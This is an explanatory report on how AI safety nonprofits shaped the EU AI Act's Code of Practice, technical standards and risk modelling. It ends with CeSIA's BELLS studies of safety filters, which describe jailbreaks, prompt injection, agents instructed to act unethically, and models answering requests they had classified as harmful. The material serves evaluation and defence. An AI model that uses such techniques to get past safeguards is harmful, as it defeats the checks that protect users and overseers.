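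The first draft would have had companies report near misses to the AI Office too. In the final version, a near miss matters mainly as background to a serious incident that did happen, or as a reason for the company to review its own safety framework. This is a loss, because aviation regulators learn about most problems from near misses, before anyone dies.

Farrell worked on the subject. Pour Demain had published a piece on incident reporting for general-purpose models by the time of the March paper, and an OECD paper on AI incidents acknowledges Farrell among many contributors, including a Commission official and people from IBM and the American standards agency NIST. "Shaped" may be a fair word for some of the details, but the basic timetable came from the Act.

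### The other claims

Pour Demain Europe lists enforcement provisions as its remaining contribution to the text, but it is unclear which provisions it means. The AI Office's powers come from the Act, and the Code cannot add to them. The closest provisions in the Code are duties on companies that make the Office's job easier, such as giving it an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days. The chairs' first draft already included a looser version of that duty.

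The group also says it coordinated AI safety organisations at key moments. This seems plausible, because participants had trouble finding each other. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and never got one. She told Corporate Europe Observatory that she wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards. Someone who already knew the other safety groups and could circulate a shared position before a short deadline would have been useful, even if the work didn't lead to any particular clause.

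CeSIA makes a more general claim, listing contributions to the Code among its early work. Segerie describes himself more specifically as an official evaluator on harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every company following the safety chapter must assess. But evaluating is a different job from drafting, and the role can't be traced to a clause that anyone could check.

SaferAI does not appear to claim credit for any particular passage, although it might have the best case for influence based on the Code's similarity to its proposals. The Code requires companies to map how a harm could occur, define risk tiers in advance, and assign risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. These requirements are similar to what SaferAI has been asking for, but also to ordinary risk management in banks and chemical plants, and the first draft of the Code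 already had severity tiers and board-level responsibility.

The Code's requirements on thresholds are much weaker than an aircraft regulator would expect. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them. In the hospital example, the company would choose whether to act at 20, 50 or 80 break-ins.

### Companies had better access

On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published an investigation into how the Code was drafted. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. They interviewed insiders, some of them anonymously, and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had submitted to member states. They concluded that large technology companies had structural advantages and used them to weaken the Code.

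Model providers' main advantage was a series of workshops where they could talk to the chairs directly. Fifteen of the companies invited were American, nearly half the total. The other 350 or so organisations took part in working group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand through a polling tool, others voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During the meetings, participants could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

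The Commission rejected the finding. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said nobody had received "structural favouring" and all participants could engage through the same channels. I don't see how the claim about channels can be right, since the chairs' own *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists provider workshops as a source of feedback alongside the working group meetings. Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers, which is true in terms of the number of participants.

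Holding the workshops was still arguably reasonable, because the providers know how their models work and a voluntary code that none of them signed would be pointless. Farrell told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

The strongest evidence that the companies' lobbying worked concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should move from the compulsory risks to the optional ones, and the chairs moved it in the third draft. This is better evidence of influence than any of the nonprofits can offer, because the companies asked for one specific change in writing and then got it. It isn't proof, because the American government was pressing the Commission at the same time, Virkkunen had promised that the Code would create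 no extra burden, and the chairs may simply have accepted the companies' legal argument.

The final text has four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. That list suits AI safety nonprofits fairly well, but other groups much less. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025) argued that leaving other risks off the compulsory list could mislead providers about their duties under the Act. The choice of chairs may explain the outcome better than any submission does, because Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical measures, has warned publicly about loss of control for years.

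The complaints grew stronger towards the end. In June 2025 Paul Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz is a former Commission director, which lends the claim some weight, but Oueslati worked at The Future Society, which had its own stake in the result. In ALLAI's *Open Letter*, other experts asked von der Leyen to resist last-minute attacks on the Code.

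Small groups faced problems besides access. According to Chatham House, some participants praised the process for its openness but found its speed and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. Many civil society organisations had one or two people following the whole process. A group with someone who understood basic machine learning could answer the chairs' questions within two weeks, but a writers' association mostly could not.

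### From drafting to enforcement

In November 2025 the Commission published a template for incident reports, with fields that follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Reporting incidents under the Code is now mostly a matter of filling in a form, but somebody still has to decide how much evaluator access is "appropriate" for a given model and risk.

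Pour Demain's "glass-box" proposal could matter most here. Under the Code, companies are supposed to consider the security risks of deeper access, and a reluctant company can use those risks as a reason to offer less. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the company's premises, but they concede that this is hard to require across borders without an international body like the one for nuclear energy. For remote work, they consider trusted execution environments the most promising safeguard. These are sealed areas of a chip whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read, but nobody knew, they add, whether the technology could handle models with billions of parameters. They write that computing on encrypted data was far from ready for modern language models.

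They deserve credit for this candour, but a company that wanted to refuse remote access could cite the paper in its defence. Unless those technical limits have eased since March 2025, the practical option is probably a supervised visit with a good confidentiality agreement.

Pour Demain has also written a report on the AI Office's funding and staffing needs, which seems to be the source of its target of 160 staff by 2030. A joint statement with signatories from civil society and industry accompanied the report. The industry signatories may prefer a regulator with enough staff to answer their questions.

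Pour Demain says this work contributed to a statement by the European Parliament and to the 40 new posts. Another possible explanation is the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, which by then was enough to make politicians ask about enforcement. After the revelations about Mythos, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Parliament, asked the Commission whether it had the technical capacity to enforce the rules, according to Agence Europe. Pour Demain's report helps in a more modest way, by giving politicians who want a bigger AI Office a figure for how big it should be.

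The November 2026 letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, was more forceful. They asked for public capacity to verify what companies declare and for support for a Canadian proposal to create an international Technology Stability Board for AI. In Uuk's summary, they also asked the EU to follow up the Commission's information requests with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They addressed the letter to the heads of government in the European Council, who set the EU's political direction and agree its long-term budget, though they don't handle cases under the Act. The AI Office will need political backing and money if it takes on a large American company.

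CeSIA is also working on public opinion, which a minister might find more persuasive than a technical argument. According to CeSIA's *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*, a poll it commissioned found that 42% of French people wanted to pause or significantly slow AI development, while 8% wanted to speed it up.

A few people connected to these groups now have a more direct role in enforcement. Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, is vice-chair of the Scientific Panel, which can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Philip Fox of KIRA helped write the Transformative AI Strategy for Europe, which one of its contributors presented on 18 November 2026 to the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act.

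## How do they help write technical standards?

Nonprofit staff can write the text themselves in a European standards committee, whereas they could mostly only comment on the Code of Practice from outside. Among the groups described here, SaferAI does most of this work, through James Gealy's roles on a European risk management standard and an international specification for testing language models. Both documents are unfinished and leave out most of what the AI Act requires of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic as makers of general-purpose models.

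### How a European standard is made

The European Commission starts the process by sending a formal request to the European standards bodies. For the AI Act, it sent one in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, and amended it in 2025. CEN and CENELEC had already set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. National bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France appoint the experts, who write the drafts in working groups. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law to the experts, but do not draft. Seven officials had this role in February 2026, when the Commission answered questions from the European Ombudsman.

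Once a draft is mature, the 34 national members put it out to "public enquiry", where they collect comments from anyone interested and then vote. The draft needs the support of enough countries, representing enough of the population. Normally the experts then revise the text and the members hold a final vote. Commission officials check the finished standard against the Act and the original request. The standard gains legal effect only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The European Parliament and member states can still object after that, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

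EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard so far to go from draft to citation by the Commission. It covers quality management, roughly how a company organises itself so that its AI systems comply. The draft failed its enquiry vote in January 2026, missing the thresholds for both the number of countries in favour and the population they represent, and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June, according to their announcement *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

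### Getting a seat, and what it costs

Commenting on a draft is fairly easy. All the national bodies provide drafts to anyone who asks, and 31 of the 34 have an online platform for comments, as CEN (2025) reported. Drafts aren't always free, though, and DIN charges at least €173.40 for the risk management draft, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026).

To help write a draft, a nonprofit normally joins the AI committee of its national standards body, which can then send one of the nonprofit's staff to JTC 21. SaferAI seems to have done this, since its representatives attended JTC 21's November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen as part of national delegations, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). European associations can also take part directly, without a vote. Four have a special status in EU law and receive EU grants: ETUC for workers, ANEC for consumers,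 ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for small firms.

National bodies set their own participation fees, but for a small organisation, staff time is probably a bigger burden than the fees. The Copenhagen plenary lasted four days, working groups meet between plenaries, and the draft on risk management is 71 pages long. EN 18286 received 1,288 comments, and a drafting group that spent five minutes on each would need 107 hours, or nearly three working weeks for every member.

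A large company can give this job to a standards department. At a CEN and CENELEC event in January 2026, ETUC (2026), which represents trade unions, complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. As a rough guide to the cost, the Commission pays an average of €366,000 a year to ETUC and €1.37 million a year to ANEC for all their standards work, of which AI is one part. SaferAI is not one of the four associations that receive these grants, so it has to find the money elsewhere, but it has advertised for a Standards Researcher.

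### EN 18228 on risk management

Gealy is co-project leader of EN 18228, according to the AI Standards Hub. A project leader organises the drafting and turns comments into new wording. This gives him considerable influence over what the group discusses and which text it starts from, but he can't keep a sentence that the group rejects. The working group's chair comes from Small Business Standards.

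Under the draft, companies that provide AI systems would have to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse they could reasonably foresee, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They would then have to reduce any risk that is too high and keep monitoring the system after its release.

The draft would also require each company to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) states in its scope that it does not specify acceptable levels of risk. This will disappoint anyone who hoped for limits like those for aircraft, but it isn't necessarily a result of lobbying. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, has an almost identical sentence, and medical devices are not usually considered lightly regulated.

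Work on EN 18228 began in April 2024, and the committee submitted the draft to enquiry on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months behind schedule. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. The comment period in Finland ended on 9 July, according to SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026), but DIN's enquiry on a German and English version ran until 11 November, so the drafters are probably still working through comments.

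### ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 on testing language models

The specification that Gealy edits, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, belongs to a different system, run by the worldwide standards bodies ISO and IEC. "TS" stands for technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. Singapore proposed this one, and it was on the agenda when more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies met there in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). In June 2026 ISO listed it at stage 20.00, meaning a working group had prepared a draft but the document was still far from publication.

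The specification covers systems that take a written prompt and produce text. It is meant to give testers common rules for red teaming, interpreting the results and documenting their work. A benchmark scores a model against a target set in advance, whereas red teamers look for failures without a preset target. BSI, the British standards body, describes the two methods as complementary.

Rules like these could settle disputes such as the one over how to count refusals. If a specification required testers to report refusals separately, a regulator could calculate the score under each way of counting. The editor is well placed to suggest such a rule, although others also work on the text, including members of MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks.

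It is hard to tell how much of either document is SaferAI's own work. On an older recruitment page, SaferAI claims "significant contributions" on risk management for large language models, through JTC 21 and two other bodies. But JTC 21 does not publish its minutes or working documents, so outsiders can verify little beyond Gealy's titles.

### What difference does one word make?

In a standard, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. The following invented clause concerns software that sorts emergency calls by urgency, which the AI Act treats as high-risk.

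| Wording of the clause | What the company would have to prove |
|---|---|
| The provider should perform adequate testing of whether the system recognises life-threatening calls. | Nothing. It can skip the test and still claim to follow the standard. |
| The provider shall perform adequate testing of whether the system recognises life-threatening calls. | That it ran a test and has some argument for calling it adequate. |
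| The provider shall test the system on at least 1,000 life-threatening calls not used in its development, and shall show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 2% of such calls. | No more than 12 misses if it tests 1,000 calls, with records that allow someone else to repeat the count. |

The limit is 12 misses, not 19, because of the 95% confidence level. A company that missed 15 calls out of 1,000 would observe a miss rate of 1.5%, but a system with a true rate of 2% would do at least that well by luck about 15% of the time. With 12 misses or fewer, that chance falls below 5%.

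The company could still make the test easy by choosing clear recordings of calm callers, so an engineer on the committee might ask for separate results for calls with background noise and for callers who speak the language badly. Each group would need at least 149 calls, because with fewer, even a perfect score could not show a miss rate below 2% at this level of confidence.

Vague wording can also prevent a standard from having legal effect. Commission officials use a checklist to assess whether a draft leaves no room for arbitrary choices and includes reproducible tests that let a company demonstrate compliance objectively. When they reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

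EN 18228 could not include the 2% figure because it lets the company decide what level is acceptable. A realistic version would require the company to set a maximum miss rate before the test, justify it, and report how the result compares. The company could choose 5%, but it couldn't start with 2% and switch to 5% after a bad result. This is weaker than a fixed limit, but an auditor could still check compliance.

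### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk AI systems. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and it refers their providers to the Code of Practice instead, according to the updated version of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

If a firm builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's latest model, EN 18228 would help it assess whether the tool treats applicants unfairly. The standard would not help OpenAI assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, a systemic risk covered by other articles of the Act.

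This is an odd fit for SaferAI, which says it is particularly concerned with extreme risks from advanced AI. The best argument for the work may be that it prepares SaferAI for a later standard on general-purpose models. If the Commission requests one, someone who has already led a project in JTC 21 would be an obvious person to help write it, and the vocabulary of EN 18228 would be a natural starting point. JTC 21 is unlikely to start one on its own soon, because in September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed new proposals outside the Commission's request until the enquiries on the requested standards are complete, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025).

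ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 covers chatbots built on large language models, which are closer to the systems that worry SaferAI most. It has no legal force in the EU, and the Commission doesn't automatically accept international documents that European bodies adopt. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, as a way to meet the Act's quality management requirement after finding that the standard and the Act use "risk" in fundamentally different senses. A testing method would probably raise fewer such conflicts than a management system, and the AI Office could use a good method without citing it.

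### The delays and the digital omnibus

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission extended it that June. The Parliament's briefing gives the new deadline as August 2025, while CEN and CENELEC's presentation to the Council of the EU gives August 2026. Either way, most of the standards are late. According to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, JTC 21 still had 35 documents in development in July 2026. Not all of them are needed for the Act.

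Adam Leon Smith, an expert on AI standards, attributes the delay to a complex task, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. He adds that parts of the Act have no precedent in existing international standards. EN 18228 is an example, because it deals with managing risks to other people's rights, while companies are used to managing risks to themselves.

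In October 2025 the technical board tried to speed up the work by asking JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish certain drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the board also allowed a standard that passed its enquiry vote to skip the final vote, in which case the experts would address the comments only in the next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. The change favours organisations that already have someone on the committee, presumably including SaferAI, over nonprofits that want to join now. EN 18286 could not skip the final vote because its draft failed the enquiry.

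The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk rules was part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus on AI. CeSIA opposed the delay. In *À qui profite la simplification des règles* its staff pointed out that Article 41 of the Act allowed the Commission to write "common specifications", temporary substitutes for the missing standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman a few months later that it had no plans to write any, though it might issue guidance.

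CeSIA was right that the Commission had a legal alternative, but the Commission may not have been able to use it in time. About a dozen officials took part in the February 2025 review, and writing a full set of specifications is much more work than commenting on someone else's drafts. The Commission might have managed specifications for one or two of the most important requirements.

The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Those rules now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The dates for general-purpose model providers' duties did not change, so the delay affects the rules that SaferAI's standards work supports but not the Code of Practice.

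The new timetable leaves little time for another failure. If CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18228 at the end of March 2027 and the Commission takes about three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, companies will have roughly five months to adapt before December. A failed vote could use up all five months.

### Do companies outnumber civil society?

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission disputes this. It cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

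That figure doesn't answer the complaint, because it includes public authorities and academics, who are not civil society, and "independents", who may include consultants with corporate clients. If a committee had 200 experts, with 90 from companies and 20 from civil society groups (these numbers are also invented), the Commission's statement would be true, but companies would still outnumber civil society by more than four to one. The Commission admits that it holds no official statistics, and the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert.

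The Commission also argues that standards need industry's technical knowledge, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers from the committee. That is a fair objection to those rules, but not a reason to keep the experts' employers secret. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, seems to have similar doubts. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she told the Commission that important questions about transparency remained open and asked for a meeting about its legal powers to require more transparency.

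Being outnumbered matters less in a standards committee than it would in a parliament, because working groups decide by consensus rather than by majority vote. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but it does require that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial point. If a nonprofit expert objects to the word "adequate" and proposes a workable replacement, the group has to respond, even if 20 company experts prefer the old wording. The group can more easily ignore someone who says only that the clause is too weak.

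Votes are harder to influence because only national bodies can cast them. ETUC can submit a formal opinion, but it says this right has "limited teeth", and it doesn't have enough experts to send one to each of the 34 national committees. SaferAI has an advantage because its people sit in national delegations. If it persuades the French committee, it influences the vote of one of the most populous member countries. The failed vote on EN 18286 shows that national bodies sometimes reject a draft.

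Companies can use the same rules to block wording they dislike. A nonprofit that insists on a strict numerical limit may end up with no limit, or with a standard that is finished too late to be useful. Often, the expert's best option is to propose a requirement that companies will tolerate and outsiders can check, such as setting the maximum miss rate before the test.

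## How do they model and test AI risks for regulators?

The Code of Practice requires companies to use "state of the art" methods when they model systemic risks, but it does not define them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which methods qualify. Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, compares two leading proposals, one of them from SaferAI, where several of the authors work.

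CeSIA studies how well the filters around a model stop people from misusing it. The AI Office and the British government have both begun to fund this kind of work, so flaws in the methods could affect official decisions.

### How SaferAI puts a number on a risk

AI companies mostly decide when to add safeguards by testing what a model can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that this measures only the source of the risk. A model that is good at finding software flaws adds little risk if the criminals who use it still get stuck at the next step, but a lot if finding flaws was the only thing they couldn't do.

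SaferAI's researchers therefore estimate the harm itself, normally as the damage expected in a year. For cybercrime they multiply four factors:

*expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

SaferAI starts by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Its categories allow 560 combinations, but many are implausible (hobbyists rarely attack well-guarded military networks, for example). SaferAI kept nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a major state.

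Next, the researchers split the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, which lists 14 broad goals such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. They include a step in the risk model only if failing at it would end the attack. For each step, they estimate the chance of success given that the earlier steps worked, so they can multiply the chances together.

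They estimate every value in the risk model for a world without AI, using crime statistics, case histories and incident reports, and a security expert checks the values. They once tested the expert by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring, although deliberate errors are probably easier to spot than accidental ones.

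SaferAI uses benchmarks to link its risk estimates to AI models. It looked at more than 20 and picked Cybench, which has 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and select about five from each benchmark. For each selected task, they ask experts how likely a particular criminal group is to get through a given step with the help of an AI model, if that task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. The answers give a curve that relates benchmark score to probability. When a new model comes out, anyone can look up its score and read the probability off the curve without consulting the experts again.

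### A worked example

Take criminal gangs that lock the files of small companies and demand a ransom. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With an AI model that solves the middle task |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 40 | 50 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of then taking control of it | 40% | 50% |
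| Chance of then locking the files | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks per year | 80 | 225 |
| Damage per successful attack | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Expected damage per year | €16 million | €45 million |

Without AI, 2% of attempts succeed (10% × 40% × 50%), so 4,000 attempts lead to 80 successes. With AI, 3.75% of 6,000 attempts succeed, which makes 225. The chance of getting into the network rises by half, and no other input rises by more, but expected damage nearly triples because the increases multiply.

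SaferAI compares the increases on a logarithmic scale, so a defender can see which matters most. The scale turns multiplication into addition, so the shares add up to 100%. Getting into the network accounts for about 39% of the rise, taking control of it and the extra attempts per gang for about 22% each, and the extra gangs for the rest.

The €45 million figure is quite uncertain. If a second expert thought AI would get the gangs into 30% of networks instead of 15%, her estimate of the damage would be €90 million. SaferAI's software picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. This produces a spread of possible damage rather than a single average, in this case with one cluster around €45 million and another around €90 million.

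Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most €50 million a year in extra damage. The first expert's numbers give €29 million and the second's give €74 million, so the decision depends on a single disagreement about how gangs get in. An official who saw this would know which test to commission next. This is probably the best argument for the method, and it holds even if the total is inaccurate.

### Where the estimates come from

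In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to all nine scenarios. They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. For just one scenario, ransomware against small companies, each expert had to give about 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers in a session led by experienced forecasters and estimated again. SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, gives a cost of $10,000 and a duration of eight weeks per scenario.

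Some of the answers were odd. One expert's value for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Some experts gave answers far from the rest of the group's but still reported narrow ranges. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%.

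Because the process was so slow, the researchers used human estimates of AI's effect for only that one scenario. For the other eight, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts. Where they could compare the two panels, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their quantities were up to 70% lower, however, and because these differences multiply, the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times larger. This is a big gap for a method that relies mostly on simulated experts, and nobody knows which panel is closer to the truth.

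According to the estimates, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Expected damage fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder the attackers. The experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. This second effect is an artefact, so the result is poor evidence that AI makes spies less dangerous. The authors advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates for late 2025 are also out of date, and those for a model that can solve every task in both benchmarks are probably a better guide to the present.

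SaferAI publishes its estimates in unusual detail, and other researchers have made use of this. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares panels of simulated experts with human panels, so it needed studies that report each person's answers. Both cybersecurity studies that met its conditions came from SaferAI.

### Do benchmark scores predict real harm?

The method's main weakness is the link between the benchmark and the crime. There are no data on how much more often a gang succeeds when its AI model can solve a harder exercise, so the experts have to guess. Sometimes the exercise has little to do with the step in the attack. For example, neither benchmark tests how well a model can trick an employee into giving up a password, which matters a great deal in phishing.

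SaferAI has known about this gap from the start. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, notes that no cybersecurity benchmark links particular scores to concrete threats, such as a model running a ransomware attack by itself. In the later work, the human experts' risk estimates rose much faster with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, perhaps because BountyBench's tasks are harder and more realistic. A company that could choose its own benchmark would therefore have a reason to prefer Cybench.

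Murray and colleagues accept the criticism but reply that the alternatives also have problems. The most direct evidence would come from an "uplift study", in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Such studies are expensive, and some scenarios are impossible to test this way because researchers can't run a trial with a hostile intelligence service. They also cover only existing AI models, whereas an expert can extrapolate from a benchmark to a model not yet built. Nuclear regulators rely on expert judgement for similar reasons.

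This is a good reply for espionage but a weaker one for ordinary cybercrime, where uplift studies are feasible. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) is one such study, published at RAND, an American research organisation. Aguirre also co-wrote SaferAI's cybercrime report. A few studies like this could provide measurements for some points on the experts' curve. SaferAI's researchers have said they want to predict the results of uplift studies in advance, which would be a proper test. When they published their summary, they had not yet checked the risk models against real incidents.

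A commenter on that summary raised a more basic objection, suggesting that experts instead be shown everything known about a new AI model and asked directly how much damage it will do. The experts could then allow for effects the formula leaves out, such as more criminals attempting attacks as they become more profitable, and companies spending more on defence as losses grow. SaferAI's risk models treat the factors as independent and hold defences constant. In the worked example, the gangs' success rate nearly doubles, which might well attract more than 20 new gangs.

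SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited older research in which breaking up a question improved the estimates. Experts asked for a total may also be imagining quite different attacks. The commenter answered that if experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, the modeller's formula is hiding the disagreement. SaferAI conceded that it hadn't compared the two approaches because it lacked the time and the money to pay experts, and said it would like to use direct estimates to calibrate the detailed ones.

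The commenter seems to be right about the total. A regulator deciding whether a model can stay on the market should probably also ask for direct estimates, and treat a large difference between those and SaferAI's estimate as a warning. But SaferAI's method shows an official which step to test or defend, which a direct estimate wouldn't.

SaferAI also argues from history. For *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), its staff reviewed five other high-risk industries, and they cite nuclear power most often. In 1975 the American nuclear regulator published the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had identified seemingly minor faults as a bigger danger than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident that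 same year began with such faults.

The comparison has limits because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can list in advance the settings in which people will use general-purpose AI. The nuclear example supports starting with imperfect numbers, but it doesn't show that the numbers for AI will improve as quickly.

### Where the evidence runs out

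Other researchers have begun to use SaferAI's method to set thresholds. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues, including a CeSIA researcher, sought a common minimum for all companies. The companies' own thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, Google DeepMind's depends on the expected harm, and Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its framework in February 2026.

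For cyberattacks, they could at least do the calculation. They added a multiplier for how the company releases the model. It is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. They chose most of the values themselves, for illustration. Their starting estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage, $500 billion a year, is also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

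For biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support any numerical estimate. Attacks are rare, so there is little data for a baseline, and few people are experts in both biology and AI. Murray and colleagues note that this rarity at least puts an upper limit on the baseline. It is much less useful for estimating how much AI might raise the risk.

A regulator can use a risk model that doesn't estimate total risk to see which evidence is missing, but not to tell a company that its AI model is over the limit.

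### BELLS: testing the safeguards

SaferAI's cybercrime models leave out safeguards and assume that criminals can use everything an AI model is capable of. SaferAI justifies this by noting that people still get past the safeguards of leading models. If safeguards improve, the risk models will need to include the chance of getting past them, which somebody will have to measure. CeSIA's BELLS project has worked on such measurements since 2024.

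In *BELLS*, Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) proposed testing an AI model's safeguard separately from the model itself. The tester gives the safeguard recorded conversations, some harmful and some harmless, and checks which ones it flags. They planned tests for known problems, for new problems that the safeguard's developers had not prepared for, and for AI agents that act over many steps. Their first example was an agent test that used 200 records of an AI agent playing text adventure games. In half of the records, the agent had instructions to behave unethically.

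The next version focused on single messages to a chatbot. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) sorted messages by how harmful the request was and whether it was worded plainly or as a "jailbreak", a request disguised to get past the safeguards. They used 990 plain messages and more than 5,000 jailbreaks. Sorting both ways shows whether a filter recognises harmful requests or only suspicious wording.

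Several of the specialised filters recognised mainly the wording of a message, and some caught known jailbreaks but missed nearly all of the harmful requests in plain words. The testers got better results by simply asking general-purpose models whether a message was harmful. GPT-4 came first, catching about 87% of harmful messages, plain or disguised, and wrongly flagging 1.5% of harmless ones. The best of the five specialised filters in the main ranking was built on an older general-purpose model. Models often answered requests that they had classified as harmful when asked separately, and Mistral Large did so more than half the time.

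The latest version, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), partly reverses the main result. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers and measured speed and cost as well as detection and false alarms.

| What the system has to detect | What did best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in plain words | A specialised filter, level with two general-purpose models | The general-purpose models took two to four times as long |
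| Jailbreaks | General-purpose models, once false alarms count | Slower, and the closed models cost far more |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads) | Two specialised detectors | One of them wrongly flagged 14% of harmless messages |

False alarms explain the result for jailbreaks. One specialised detector caught 95% of harmful jailbreaks, the highest rate, but it also flagged 82% of harmless messages. The 2025 paper tested only five specialised products in its main ranking and warned that the finding might not apply to others, so the reversal does little to discredit it. The reversal does show how quickly a regulator's guidance on filters could go out of date.

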